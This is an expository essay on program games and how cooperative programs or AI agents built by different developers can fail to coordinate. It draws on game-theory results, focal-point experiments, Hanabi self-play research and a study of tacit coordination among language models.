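# Choosing and Standardizing Cooperation Protocols Across Independently Developed AI Systems

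## Why cooperative programs from different developers can fail together

A program game is a model from game theory in which each principal (a person, company or state) submits a computer program to act for it. The programs read one another's source code, and then each picks a move. A program can therefore make its cooperation conditional on the other program being of a suitable kind. This lets parties who would otherwise get a poor result reach a good one that neither has any reason to abandon.

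Many such programs exist, and each cooperates with copies of itself. But two different programs whose developers worked independently may fail to cooperate with each other. Their principals then do no better than if they had never tried to cooperate.

The model has gained some practical interest now that companies build AI agents that deal with other companies' agents. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) lists possible uses of the model, including the design of AI agents by different principals, smart contracts (code that carries out a deal automatically) and even exchanges between language models, where the "program" is a prompt that a human writes and the language model interprets. The model is still an idealization because it assumes that players can read each other's code exactly and that they agree to take part, as *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility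 Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) acknowledges.

### The base game and the program game

The underlying interaction, whose actions the programs choose, is the base game. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect, and in the version that Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses, the payoffs are as follows (player 1's first):

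| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). So two ordinary players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open.

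Now let programs do the choosing. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two programs, and p₁(p₂) for the action that p₁ picks after reading p₂. Player *i* receives

uᵢ( p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁) )

where uᵢ is simply that player's payoff in the base game. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by replacing only their own program. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium of game theory, with the difference that the players choose programs instead of actions.

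A program that runs forever never picks an action, so Tennenholtz uses a simple language without loops, while Oesterheld also allows a rule that counts a program that never halts as, for example, defecting. A program that compares itself with another also needs access to its own text. The model can provide that access, but it doesn't have to, because programmers can write programs that reproduce their own source code, called quines.

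### The copy-matching program

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It has several names, including CliqueBot and "Cooperate with Copies", and is called the copy-matching program here. It works because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, a fact that Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann's early work on computers.

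If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If player 1 switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so player 2's program defects and player 1 gets only 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players play the game only once and cannot punish defection in later rounds.

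Several people found this independently. Oesterheld credits the first versions to Preston McAfee (1984) and Howard (*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1988), followed by Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and then Tennenholtz. Howard wrote out a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when given its own text as input and "Different Program" when given anything else.

Howard also saw the weakness. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) reports his remark that adding a few spaces, which in most programming languages doesn't change what a program does, is enough to produce a player of a different "type". Suppose two developers both write the copy-matching program, but one leaves a stray space at the end of a line. Each program reads the other, finds a difference and defects. Both developers hoped to cooperate and wrote working programs, but they get 1 each instead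 of 3.

From the developers' side the situation now looks like this:

| | Developer 2 submits A | Developer 2 submits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 submits A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Developer 1 submits B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither developer is tempted to cheat. Each would submit B if they knew the other had, and the only difficulty is that they submit without knowing. Suppose ten wordings of the program are equally natural and each developer picks one at random. They match one time in ten, so the average payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, barely more than they would get by defecting outright.

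Comparing the programs' behavior instead of their text does not solve the problem in general. Van der Hoek and colleagues explained that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. Later designs drop the comparison and either search for a proof that the other program will cooperate or run it to see whether it does. These designs tolerate more differences between programs, but they require developers to make other choices.

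### How much the programs can support

So far we have considered only one good outcome, mutual cooperation, and one obstacle to it, which is that developers may write the same program differently. But copy-matching can support many other outcomes, and Tennenholtz worked out exactly which ones.

He needed two notions. A payoff pair is *feasible* if the players can produce it in the base game by some choice of strategies, where a strategy may involve randomizing. And each player has a *threat point*, the lowest payoff to which the other can hold them when they respond as well as they can:

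vᵢ = min over sⱼ of ( max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, sⱼ) )

Here sᵢ is player *i*'s strategy and sⱼ the other player's. With two players, this number equals what player *i* can guarantee alone, whatever the other does. The theorem is then:

{ payoff pairs of program equilibria } = { (u₁(s), u₂(s)) : u₁(s) ≥ v₁ and u₂(s) ≥ v₂ }

where s = (s₁, s₂) runs over all pairs of strategies. In words, every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least what they can guarantee alone is the result of some program equilibrium, and no other pair is. Game theorists call results of this shape folk theorems. The familiar ones concern games that repeat without end, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds.

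In Tennenholtz's proof, the program itself carries out the punishment. For any target that meets the condition, both players submit the same program, which contains the target strategies and a punishment for each player. If the two submitted texts match, each program plays its part of the target. If they differ, the program plays a strategy that holds the other player down to the threat point. A player who deviates gets at most vᵢ, and the target already gives at least that, so deviating gains nothing. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than vᵢ, because that player could submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays the strategy that guarantees vᵢ.

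In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both threat points are 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibrium outcomes, but so can lopsided arrangements. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, so player 1 averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 3.5. Both averages exceed 1, so some pair of programs makes this arrangement an equilibrium. Player 1 does best to accept it because player 2's program defects against any program whose text differs from the one it expects.

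The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it gives developers very little help in deciding what to write or predicting which cooperative outcome to expect. Its proof also relies on comparing program texts, which makes it fragile in the same way as the copy-matching program. If a program built for (3, 3) meets one built for (1.5, 3.5), their texts differ, so each applies its punishment to the other and both players get 1.

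### Different tests and different aims

Two things can go wrong here, and they call for different remedies.

Programs that aim at the same outcome can fail to cooperate because their tests are incompatible. A program's *scheme* is the test it uses to decide whether to cooperate. Two copy-matching programs have different schemes if their texts differ by even a space, and a copy-matching program has a different scheme from one that looks for a proof. Oesterheld shows that the copy-matching program defects against all four of the more tolerant designs he examines, and that none of them cooperates with it. The principals then lose the benefits of cooperation even though they had no disagreement.

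Alternatively, programs may aim at different outcomes. Where several outcomes would benefit everyone, a program needs a *selection rule* to pick one. A scheme and a selection rule together make up a *protocol*. Two programs can understand each other's code perfectly and still have selection rules that pick different outcomes.

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the clash with the Scheduling Game, in which two principals have their AI assistants schedule a meeting in one of three slots. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

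| What the assistants choose | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

Principal 1 likes slot 1 best and principal 2 likes slot 2 best. Slot 3 treats them alike, but it is a poor compromise because it gives principal 1 two points less than slot 1 does and principal 2 no more. The folk theorem does not help them choose, because all three meetings can be program equilibria. Each meeting gives both principals at least 1, which is more than the 3/7 that a hostile opponent could hold either of them to by mixing the slots in the worst proportions.

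Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each principal 2 on average if both assistants see the same coin. If each tosses its own, they pick the same slot only half the time and the average drops to 1. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only programs that randomize separately. Kalai and colleagues later proved a folk theorem for shared randomness in a more general model of commitment, which *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* takes as one of its starting points. But the developers would still have to agree on a shared coin.

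In the Scheduling Game, the assistants can fail to coordinate even when both principals reason carefully. Suppose principal 1 thinks the other assistant probably runs the program "choose slot 1 if the other program's text is 'always slot 1'; otherwise choose slot 2". This is a reasonable expectation, because the program chooses principal 2's preferred slot unless the other program can never choose it. Principal 1's best response is to submit "always slot 1", which earns 3. Principal 2 reasons the same way with the slots reversed and submits "always slot 2". The assistants then choose different slots, and both principals get nothing.

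Principals don't need to be very confident in their beliefs to end up there. Suppose principal 1 thinks the other program is either the yielding one, with probability *q*, or "always slot 2". Submitting "always slot 1" then gives an average payoff of 3*q*, and any other program gives at most 1, so "always slot 1" is the better choice when *q* is above one third. Both principals can hold such a belief at once, and both can be wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a subjective equilibrium, in which each program is the best choice given its principal's beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. They add that earlier work on program games mostly studied the equilibria themselves and gave little attention to players who fail to coordinate on the same one.

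### Two teams, each with a fair solution

Clifton (2020) argues in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* that agents from two developers may fail to get along even if both developers train their agents to be fair.

In Clifton's model, each principal makes a single move, choosing which agent to deploy, and the agents act for them from then on. The agents are learning algorithms, and Clifton assumes that each faithfully pursues what its principal values, in order to separate coordination problems from control problems. Ideally, the agents would satisfy two conditions. Their joint behavior would be the best available according to some welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for all the principals together (for instance, by summing their payoffs). And no principal would gain by deploying a different agent. Many combinations of agents can meet both conditions,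 even when the principals have agreed on the welfare function. If the principals deploy agents from different combinations, neither condition is guaranteed to hold.

He works through a lopsided version of the game of Chicken, repeated indefinitely. Each player wants the other to give way, and both suffer badly if neither does. One fair-looking solution is to take turns, which gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5. Another is to equalize the payoffs, which takes twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other. Player 2 might also claim a larger share by arguing that it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it. Each of these solutions can be an equilibrium if the players punish departures from it. But an agent that expects alternation will see the twelve-to-seven schedule as a breach and punish it.

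Suppose two AI teams each train a population of agents until they settle into a stable pattern that does well on some reasonable measure of welfare. Each team tests its own agents against one another and finds them cooperative. Clifton argues that the two populations will probably have settled into different equilibria, so "disaster could still arise" when they meet. This differs from the more familiar worry that agents trained only against themselves do badly with human partners because humans make mistakes. Here both agents play equilibrium strategies without error, but from different equilibria, so no test of either population alone would reveal the problem.

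The argument is theoretical, and its weakest step is the claim that two teams will probably pick different equilibria. The folk theorems establish only that different equilibria exist. Whether the teams pick different ones depends on how they choose, what they have read and what they know of each other's work.

A commenter on the post raised a different objection: if the principals really are cooperating, they could deploy a single agent or agree in advance on exactly which equilibrium their two agents will play. The commenter argued that a selection problem arises only when agents do not know who their partner is, so it would be clearer to call the problem ignorance of one's partner and not mention equilibria. The commenter added that even one agent knowing its partner would be enough for a fairly good result.

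Clifton agreed that the problem involves not knowing one's partner. But he added that principals who design agents are unusual in that they can, at least in theory, give the agents this knowledge by settling their agents' features that matter for the game before the agents meet. He also doubted that an agent could simply act optimally and ignore equilibria, since he knew of no good notion of optimal play that does not depend on what the other players do. Another commenter took a middle position, arguing that an agent can know a lot about its partner and still miscoordinate, because agents may meet in far more situations than their developers can settle in advance.

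Program games help clarify this exchange because each program can read the other's full code. The copy-matching program still defects against its near-twin, and "Always slot 1" would act the same way whatever code it read. The problem is what the developers don't know when they write the programs, since that is when they decide how their program will respond to whatever it finds. So the commenter is right that ignorance is the root cause, but giving the agents better information about each other when they meet does not by itself solve the problem. Either the developers' choices have to be coordinated beforehand, or the programs have to be flexible enough that those choices matter less.

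There are six main views on how independently developed programs might come to cooperate. Some theorists expect developers to converge, without discussion, on whichever program seems most obvious. Others argue that the size of the gains and the risk of a mismatch together make one program the sensible choice. Others would write programs that accept several schemes besides their own, so that developers need not all pick the same one. Some would have the parties negotiate over the protocol, because different protocols favor different parties. Advocates of a standard want developers to agree on a written specification before deployment, and perhaps also on the starting assumptions their agents make about one another. Still others hope that agents that deal with each other often enough will develop conventions that nobody had to design.

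## The view that designers will converge on the obvious program

Developers may not need an agreement if one cooperative program stands out from the rest, because each developer can submit it and expect the others to have noticed it too. An option that people choose in this way, without communicating, is called a focal point, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The simplest games he used to illustrate it resemble the developers' problem with the copy-matching program, because several outcomes are equally good and the players only have to choose the same one.

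### How people coordinate without talking

In one of Schelling's informal experiments, people had to write down a positive whole number and would win a reward if a partner wrote the same one. Any number would win if both partners chose it, so ordinary game theory gives no reason to prefer one. Yet two-fifths of the players wrote 1, according to *Focal Points* (Janssen, 1997), an overview of the early research. People who had to write down a number without matching a partner gave a wide variety of answers. Schelling's explanation was that there are many favorite numbers, such as 3 and 7, but only one smallest number. The players who chose 1 had looked for a rule that would lead two people to the same answer.

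Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran the first controlled experiments of this kind in a series of papers that includes *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They asked participants to name a car manufacturer, a mountain or a year, and gave each question a coordination index, the probability that two participants drawn at random give the same answer. If people chose at random among *n* answers, the index would be 1/*n*. The three questions scored 0.80, 0.79 and 0.51, as Janssen reports, and participants who were not trying to match anyone scored much lower.

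That gap can't be explained by what Mehta and her coauthors call primary salience alone, where people name whatever first comes to mind, because they would then give the same answers whether or not they had a partner to match. They might instead name what they think will first come to the other person's mind (secondary salience), or look for a rule that would succeed if both people followed it (Schelling salience). It is harder to choose between these two explanations. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) describes two experiments that compared an explanation based on beliefs about other people's first inclinations with one based on reasoning as a team, and each experiment favored a different explanation.

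Outsiders also find it hard to predict which option will be focal. In another part of the research, Mehta and her coauthors wrote down in advance the rules they expected players to use in ten games. The rules yielded predictions for eight of the games, mostly correct ones. But players coordinated almost as well in the two games where the rules yielded no prediction, so they were using cues that the experimenters had not thought of.

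### Why a careful reasoner would follow a cue

People clearly do use focal points, but developers who reason carefully will want to know why they should. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to explain this in 1975 with two people who want to meet at one of two London railway stations, St Pancras or Marylebone. Each gets 5 if they meet and 0 if they don't. One of them is coming from Leicester, and more trains from there go to St Pancras, so it is the salient choice. Gauthier said each player is choosing whether to seek the salient station or to ignore salience and toss a coin. Each gets 5 if both seek the salient station, but only 2.5 on average if either tosses a coin, so he concluded that both should go to St Pancras.

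Margaret Gilbert pointed out that Gauthier had left out the option of seeking the station that is *not* salient. If both players did this, they would also meet and get 5, so there are again two best outcomes and no reason to prefer one. The objection applies to any choice between two programs, since "the less obvious one" picks out a single program just as well as "the obvious one" does.

Michael Bacharach's answer, from 1993, works when there are more options. Suppose two players must choose the same block from ten wooden blocks. Two are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain that a player might not notice. Let *v* be the probability that the other player notices it. A player who has noticed it can choose the wavy block, which succeeds with probability *v*, or a yellow block, which succeeds at most half the time because nothing distinguishes the two yellow blocks.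 The wavy block is the better choice when *v* is above one half. A cue has to be rare enough to single out one option but obvious enough for the other player to notice.

The same reasoning applies to programs. If *k* wordings of a program are equally natural, choosing among them at random succeeds with probability 1/*k*. A developer who notices that one wording has a special feature should choose it if the other developer has more than a 1/*k* chance of having noticed the feature too. With ten wordings, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

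Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, generalized the problem by separating the game from the way each player describes it. A random process gives each player private labels for the options, and each player chooses a rule that picks a label for every description they might see. The best pair of rules for both players together depends on how closely their labels are related. To illustrate, suppose both players use the rule "choose the first option on the list." This always succeeds if they see the same list, but with *n* options in a separately shuffled order for each player, it succeeds only one time in *n*, no better than guessing.

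### What favors a single obvious program

Developers have advantages over the people in these experiments. They can think for as long as they like, and they have mostly read the same papers. They also work in teams, which may help. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a review of the experimental evidence, describes a study in which groups of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in payoffs was small.

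The history of the field also gives this view some support. Several researchers independently invented the copy-matching program. The same seems to have happened with DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), also known as the proof-based FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will. A forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, notes that three definitions from different people are equivalent: one from a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one by Vladimir Slepnev and one by James Payor. It also raises the possibility that this is more than a coincidence, and that every program of this general type that cooperates with itself, and never cooperates while the other defects, is equivalent to FairBot.

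A commenter replied that this is true only of the simplest programs. Among programs that don't use proofs about proofs, the commenter found four that nobody can exploit. Of these, only FairBot, which cooperates when it is provable that the other program cooperates (written □Q), also cooperates with itself. But a program that cooperates when □Q is itself provable (□□Q) also cooperates with itself and can't be exploited, and it is not equivalent to FairBot.

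The difference matters when either program meets PrudentBot, a stricter program that also requires a proof that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the □□Q variant. FairBot and the variant cooperate with each other, so if two developers each chose a different one, they would notice no problem until a third developer used PrudentBot. The argument comes from a forum comment, not a refereed paper, but it suggests that "the obvious program" can refer to several programs that behave alike in most tests.

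### Simplicity as the cue

Schelling's players settled on 1 because there is only one smallest number. Developers might likewise settle on the shortest program that does the job. Simplicity is an appealing cue because it doesn't obviously favor anyone and every programmer understands it.

Its first difficulty is that length depends on the programming language. A standard result in the theory of computation limits this effect. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a fixed number *c* such that the shortest program for a task in one is at most *c* characters longer than in the other, because a programmer can always write an interpreter for the second language in the first. This number hardly matters for very long programs, but an interpreter may take thousands of characters, while the programs at issue here may take fewer than a hundred, so the choice of language can easily decide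 which is shortest. In a language that gives a program direct access to its own text, the copy-matching program is a single comparison, while in other languages the programmer has to construct that text first. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* sketched a language with a built-in `prove` command, which would make FairBot about as short as the copy-matching program.

Even in a single language, programs can tie for shortest. `if other == me` and `if me == other` do the same thing and have the same length, so two developers who each pick one at random will choose different programs half the time. Developers could break ties alphabetically, but they would each have to think of that rule independently. They would also need the same idea of what the program has to do, since "always cooperate" and "always defect" are shorter than any program that checks its partner.

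The larger problem is that simplicity favors the program that can least tolerate a mismatch. Copy-matching is one of the shortest ways to sustain cooperation, but a developer who adopts it relies on others to also choose by simplicity and write exactly the same characters. More tolerant programs reduce this risk, but they are usually longer unless the language has the commands they need built in.

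Simplicity causes a different problem if developers value it for its own sake. In 1988, Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein studied repeated games in which each player submits a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The players care first about payoffs, but if two machines earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states. This preference rules out many of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows, though many remain in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It also removes threats that a machine never has to carry out, since an unused punishment state makes the machine larger and earns nothing.

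A slight preference for short programs can cause a similar problem in program games. If player 2 submits FairBot, player 1 can replace their own FairBot with "always cooperate," which is shorter and gets the same payoff of 3. Player 2 would then gain by defecting. The copy-matching program is less tolerant and more brittle than FairBot, but it avoids this problem because it defects against anything that isn't an exact copy.

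### When developers prefer different programs

So far we have assumed that no developer cares which program they all end up using. Often they will care, because different protocols divide the gains differently, and focal points work much less well in those cases.

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) showed that even a slight conflict of interest can undermine coordination on an obvious choice. The instructions asked people to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student, with each choosing between the famous Sears Tower and a less famous skyscraper. When both players would get $100 for matching at either building, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two people picked at random would match 82% of the time. When matching at one building would instead give one player $101 and the other $100, and matching at the other building would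 reverse those amounts, only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If both players' choices split that way, they match about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

The researchers also ran games in which the options were called X and Y. With payoffs of $5 each, 76% of participants chose X, which gives a 64% chance of matching. When each option paid $5 to one player and more to the other, and the two options favored different players, the chance fell to 38% with a larger payoff of $5.10, 46% with $6 and 47% with $10. Tossing coins would give 50%. According to Isoni and colleagues, when the larger payoff was $6 or $10, players mostly chose the option that favored them, so they often failed to match. At $5.10, the players whom X favored chose it less often than their partners did, which also led to mismatches.

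In the Scheduling Game, where principal 1 prefers slot 1 and principal 2 prefers slot 2, the conflict is much larger than $101 against $100. The experiments suggest that principal 2 would be reluctant to follow any cue in the name "slot 1". Raising the stakes may not help, since another study in the review tripled the payoffs and found no improvement where the players' interests conflicted.

Some cues remain effective. A 2013 experiment framed the choice as bargaining over objects on a board, where each player had a "base" and could claim the object closer to it. The table shows the share of the available money that pairs could expect to earn with and without that cue.

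| Value of the two objects | One object close to each base | No closeness cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Closeness helped even when the players wanted different outcomes, but its effect shrank as the conflict grew and had almost disappeared at 10 and 1. A cue that seems to indicate who is entitled to what may remain more effective under conflict than an arbitrary name such as X. That would be a reason for developers to prefer protocols that give each party something it already has a natural claim to.

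Conflicting preferences reduce coordination more than unequal payoffs do. A later experiment used what Isoni and colleagues call the pizza night game, in which both equilibria give the larger payoff to the same player. Pairs coordinated less often than when payoffs were equal, but more often than when each player preferred a different equilibrium. By the same logic, developers should find it easier to converge if the same company gains more under either protocol than if each company prefers a different one.

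Fairness can also serve as a cue, but it doesn't always give a single answer. In an early experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two players could pool four aces to earn £10, and each had to demand a share without talking to the other. If one player held three aces and the other held one, dividing the money in proportion to the aces gave £7.50 and £2.50, while dividing it equally gave £5 each. About half of the players in each position asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, but only 12% of those with three asked for £7.50, and another 24% asked for £6. When a player who asked for more than £5 was matched with one who asked for £5, they reached no agreement because their demands exceeded £10.

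An equal outcome may also be wasteful. In some of Crawford and colleagues' games with three options, people coordinated especially well when the option with the salient name gave both players the same low payoff. Slot 3 in the Scheduling Game could easily become focal in the same way, because it is the only slot that gives both principals the same payoff.

### Agents that learn their own conventions

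Machine learning researchers ran into a version of this problem when separately trained agents had to play together. Much of their work used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only limited hints. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves (self-play) tend to invent private codes. In one training run, a hint about red cards might come to mean "play your newest card," while another run may settle on a hint about blue cards, which works just as well.

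Researchers therefore distinguish self-play scores, which agents get with partners from their own training run, from cross-play scores, which they get with partners from other runs. In a 2020 study by Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, agents trained by self-play came close to Hanabi's maximum of 25 points with their own partners but did very badly in cross-play. Zero-shot coordination is the goal of doing well with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first.

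Their remedy was a training method called other-play, which randomly relabels the partner's version of the game, for instance by swapping the colors. A code that gives red a special meaning then stops working, so the agent learns to prefer strategies that still work after the relabeling. Cross-play scores in Hanabi rose substantially.

In a simpler game from the same work, two players each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The nine levers are interchangeable under relabeling, so the best choice is the tenth, which both agents can identify and which pays 0.9 every time. Similarly, developers facing many equally good wordings of one program might do better with a slightly worse program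 that has no close equivalents.

But other-play still requires developers to make a common choice, only at an earlier stage. The method works if they all use it and agree on which features of the game are interchangeable. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) similarly describe focal points as combinations of strategies that respect a game's symmetries and that players choose by a "meta-norm" not specific to that game. Other-play can be seen as one such norm. Developers might converge on a norm more easily than on a program, since a single norm can cover many games, but nothing in the method makes them adopt it.

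### Whether language models find the same focal points

Language models might make convergence easier, because they learn from much the same text and developers increasingly use them to write code. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well more than 20 models coordinate without communicating. Its questions came from the experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, in which about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered 14 multiple-choice questions per city.

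Each question came in three versions. In "pick," the participant simply chose an option. In "guess," they had to guess what a partner would choose, and in "coordinate," both partners were trying to match. The researchers ran each question 90 times per model, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. They scored the answers with the same kind of index as Mehta and her coauthors:

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / ( n(n − 1) )

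Here *n* is the number of answers, *mⱼ* is the number that chose option *j*, and the sum runs over all *m* options. Multiplying CI by *m* gives the normalized index, which is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and *m* if everyone agrees. With five options, the maximum is 5.

The main analysis used seven models with openly available weights from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. These models coordinated better than people in the "pick" version, where people followed their own varied tastes. The advantage shrank in the other two versions. The models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but the paper reports that people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones. The size of that gap is uncertain, because an appendix table that pools each family separately doesn't seem to show a clear win for people. In the Nottingham "coordinate" version, it lists people at 2.18,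 Llama at 2.50 and Qwen at 2.14.

The individual questions show what went wrong. Asked to match on a time of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people who were guessing mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Models also often chose whichever option came first, expecting another model to do the same. With the options in random order, this rule fails in Sugden's framework because "first" means something different to each player.

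Aharon and colleagues found that increasing the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models did not reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often produced a long justification and then chose the first option anyway. This weakens the argument that developers or their AI systems will converge if they think hard enough, although the result comes from two models and newer ones may behave differently.

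The models did much better with a different prompt, the "culture" prompt, which told a model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same city, and that it should choose what the two of them would like. With this prompt the models matched or beat people's scores in both cities. On the question about the time of the week, the index rose to 4.74 out of 5 because the models nearly always chose Saturday night. But every model received the same hint from the same researchers. Developers who work apart would each have to think of such a hint, so the result is better evidence that they should agree on a few words in advance than that they need no agreement.

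Models from a single family coordinated much better than the mixed group because their answers varied less. A developer who tests its models only against each other will therefore overestimate how well they coordinate with another company's. Mixing people and models also reduced coordination. In the "coordinate" version, pooling people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, compared with people alone.

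Two groups can have equally strong focal points and still fail to coordinate with each other. In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while models prompted to choose the most distinctive option almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The two groups' scores in the "coordinate" version were nearly identical, at 2.88 for people and 2.86 for models, but a typical person and a typical model would not have matched.

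The paper also tested a game with conflicting interests, the Bargaining Table, which resembles the 2013 experiment with objects on a board. Two players each have a square on a 9 × 9 grid and assign each disc on the grid to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disc, the player they assigned it to gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. With five discs there are 32 ways to agree completely, and each is an equilibrium. The researchers matched the models' choices with those of 93 university students from an earlier study.

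GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two GPT-oss models, behaved much like a simple cooperative rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. Total payoffs averaged about 61 when a person played with a language model, compared with about 51 for two people and −42 for two players who claimed everything. The larger model mostly benefited its human partner, whose average payoff rose from 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss model to 32.0, while the models' own average stayed near 28.5. Telling the larger model to maximize its own payoff slightly reduced that payoff, to 27.3. More reasoning again made no difference to the total.

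So two sides with conflicting interests can still coordinate when distance gives each disc a natural owner and both sides get something. But the students had made their choices before any model was involved, and the study did not match one company's model with another's over the same discs.

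## The view that payoffs and risk single out one program

Focal points depend on names, positions and other details that don't affect anyone's payoff. Some game theorists have tried to do without them, arguing that the payoffs and what each player stands to lose if the others choose differently are enough to determine which equilibrium sensible players will choose. If they are right, developers working separately could all do the same calculation and submit the same program.

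### One equilibrium for every game

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the most ambitious version of this idea in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Van Damme (2002) writes in *Strategic Equilibrium* that their theory rests on three requirements. It must recommend exactly one strategy to each player, leave no player able to gain by deviating alone, and apply to every game, whatever the context. Because only the game's mathematical structure counts, the solution must treat two players alike if the game does.

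Harsanyi and Selten compared equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it is better for every player. It *risk-dominates* another if it is the safer choice for players who don't know which of the two the others will play. The two criteria can rank equilibria differently, as in the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch hares alone.

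| | Player 2 hunts the stag | Player 2 hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 hunts hares** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant. But a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, while a player who hunts hares always gets at least 2, so hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other player will hunt it with a probability above two thirds.

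For two players with two options each, the test for risk dominance uses *deviation losses*. Let dᵢ(a) be what player *i* loses by switching away from equilibrium *a* while the other player stays. Then *a* risk-dominates *b* if

d₁(a) × d₂(a) > d₁(b) × d₂(b)

A player who leaves the stag equilibrium alone gets 3 instead of 4, so the product of the two players' losses is 1 × 1 = 1. A player who leaves the hare equilibrium alone gets 0 instead of 2, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4, and hunting hares is risk-dominant. Van Damme explains that multiplying the losses always favors the equilibrium that is the best choice for a wider range of beliefs about the other player. Where the two criteria conflict, the 1988 theory gives priority to payoff dominance, so it selects the stag equilibrium.

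### Cooperation against defection

The same test works for programs. The table below uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, in which a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. It includes the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Two of these FairBots always cooperate with each other, because each run starts another until one cooperates outright, and every earlier run copies that choice. Each entry is the row program's average payoff against the column program, with ε = 0.1.

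| | Copy-matching | ε-grounded FairBot | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching** | 3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The first comparison is between copy-matching and "always defect". A developer who abandons copy-matching alone gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2, so the product of the two developers' losses is 2 × 2 = 4 for cooperation. A developer who abandons defection alone loses nothing, so the product for defection is 0. Cooperation wins on both criteria because a developer loses nothing when a match fails. The product test is meant for equilibria that a player can only leave at a loss, and mutual defection isn't one here. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the test, since copy-matching never does worse than defection in the table and does better when it meets a copy.

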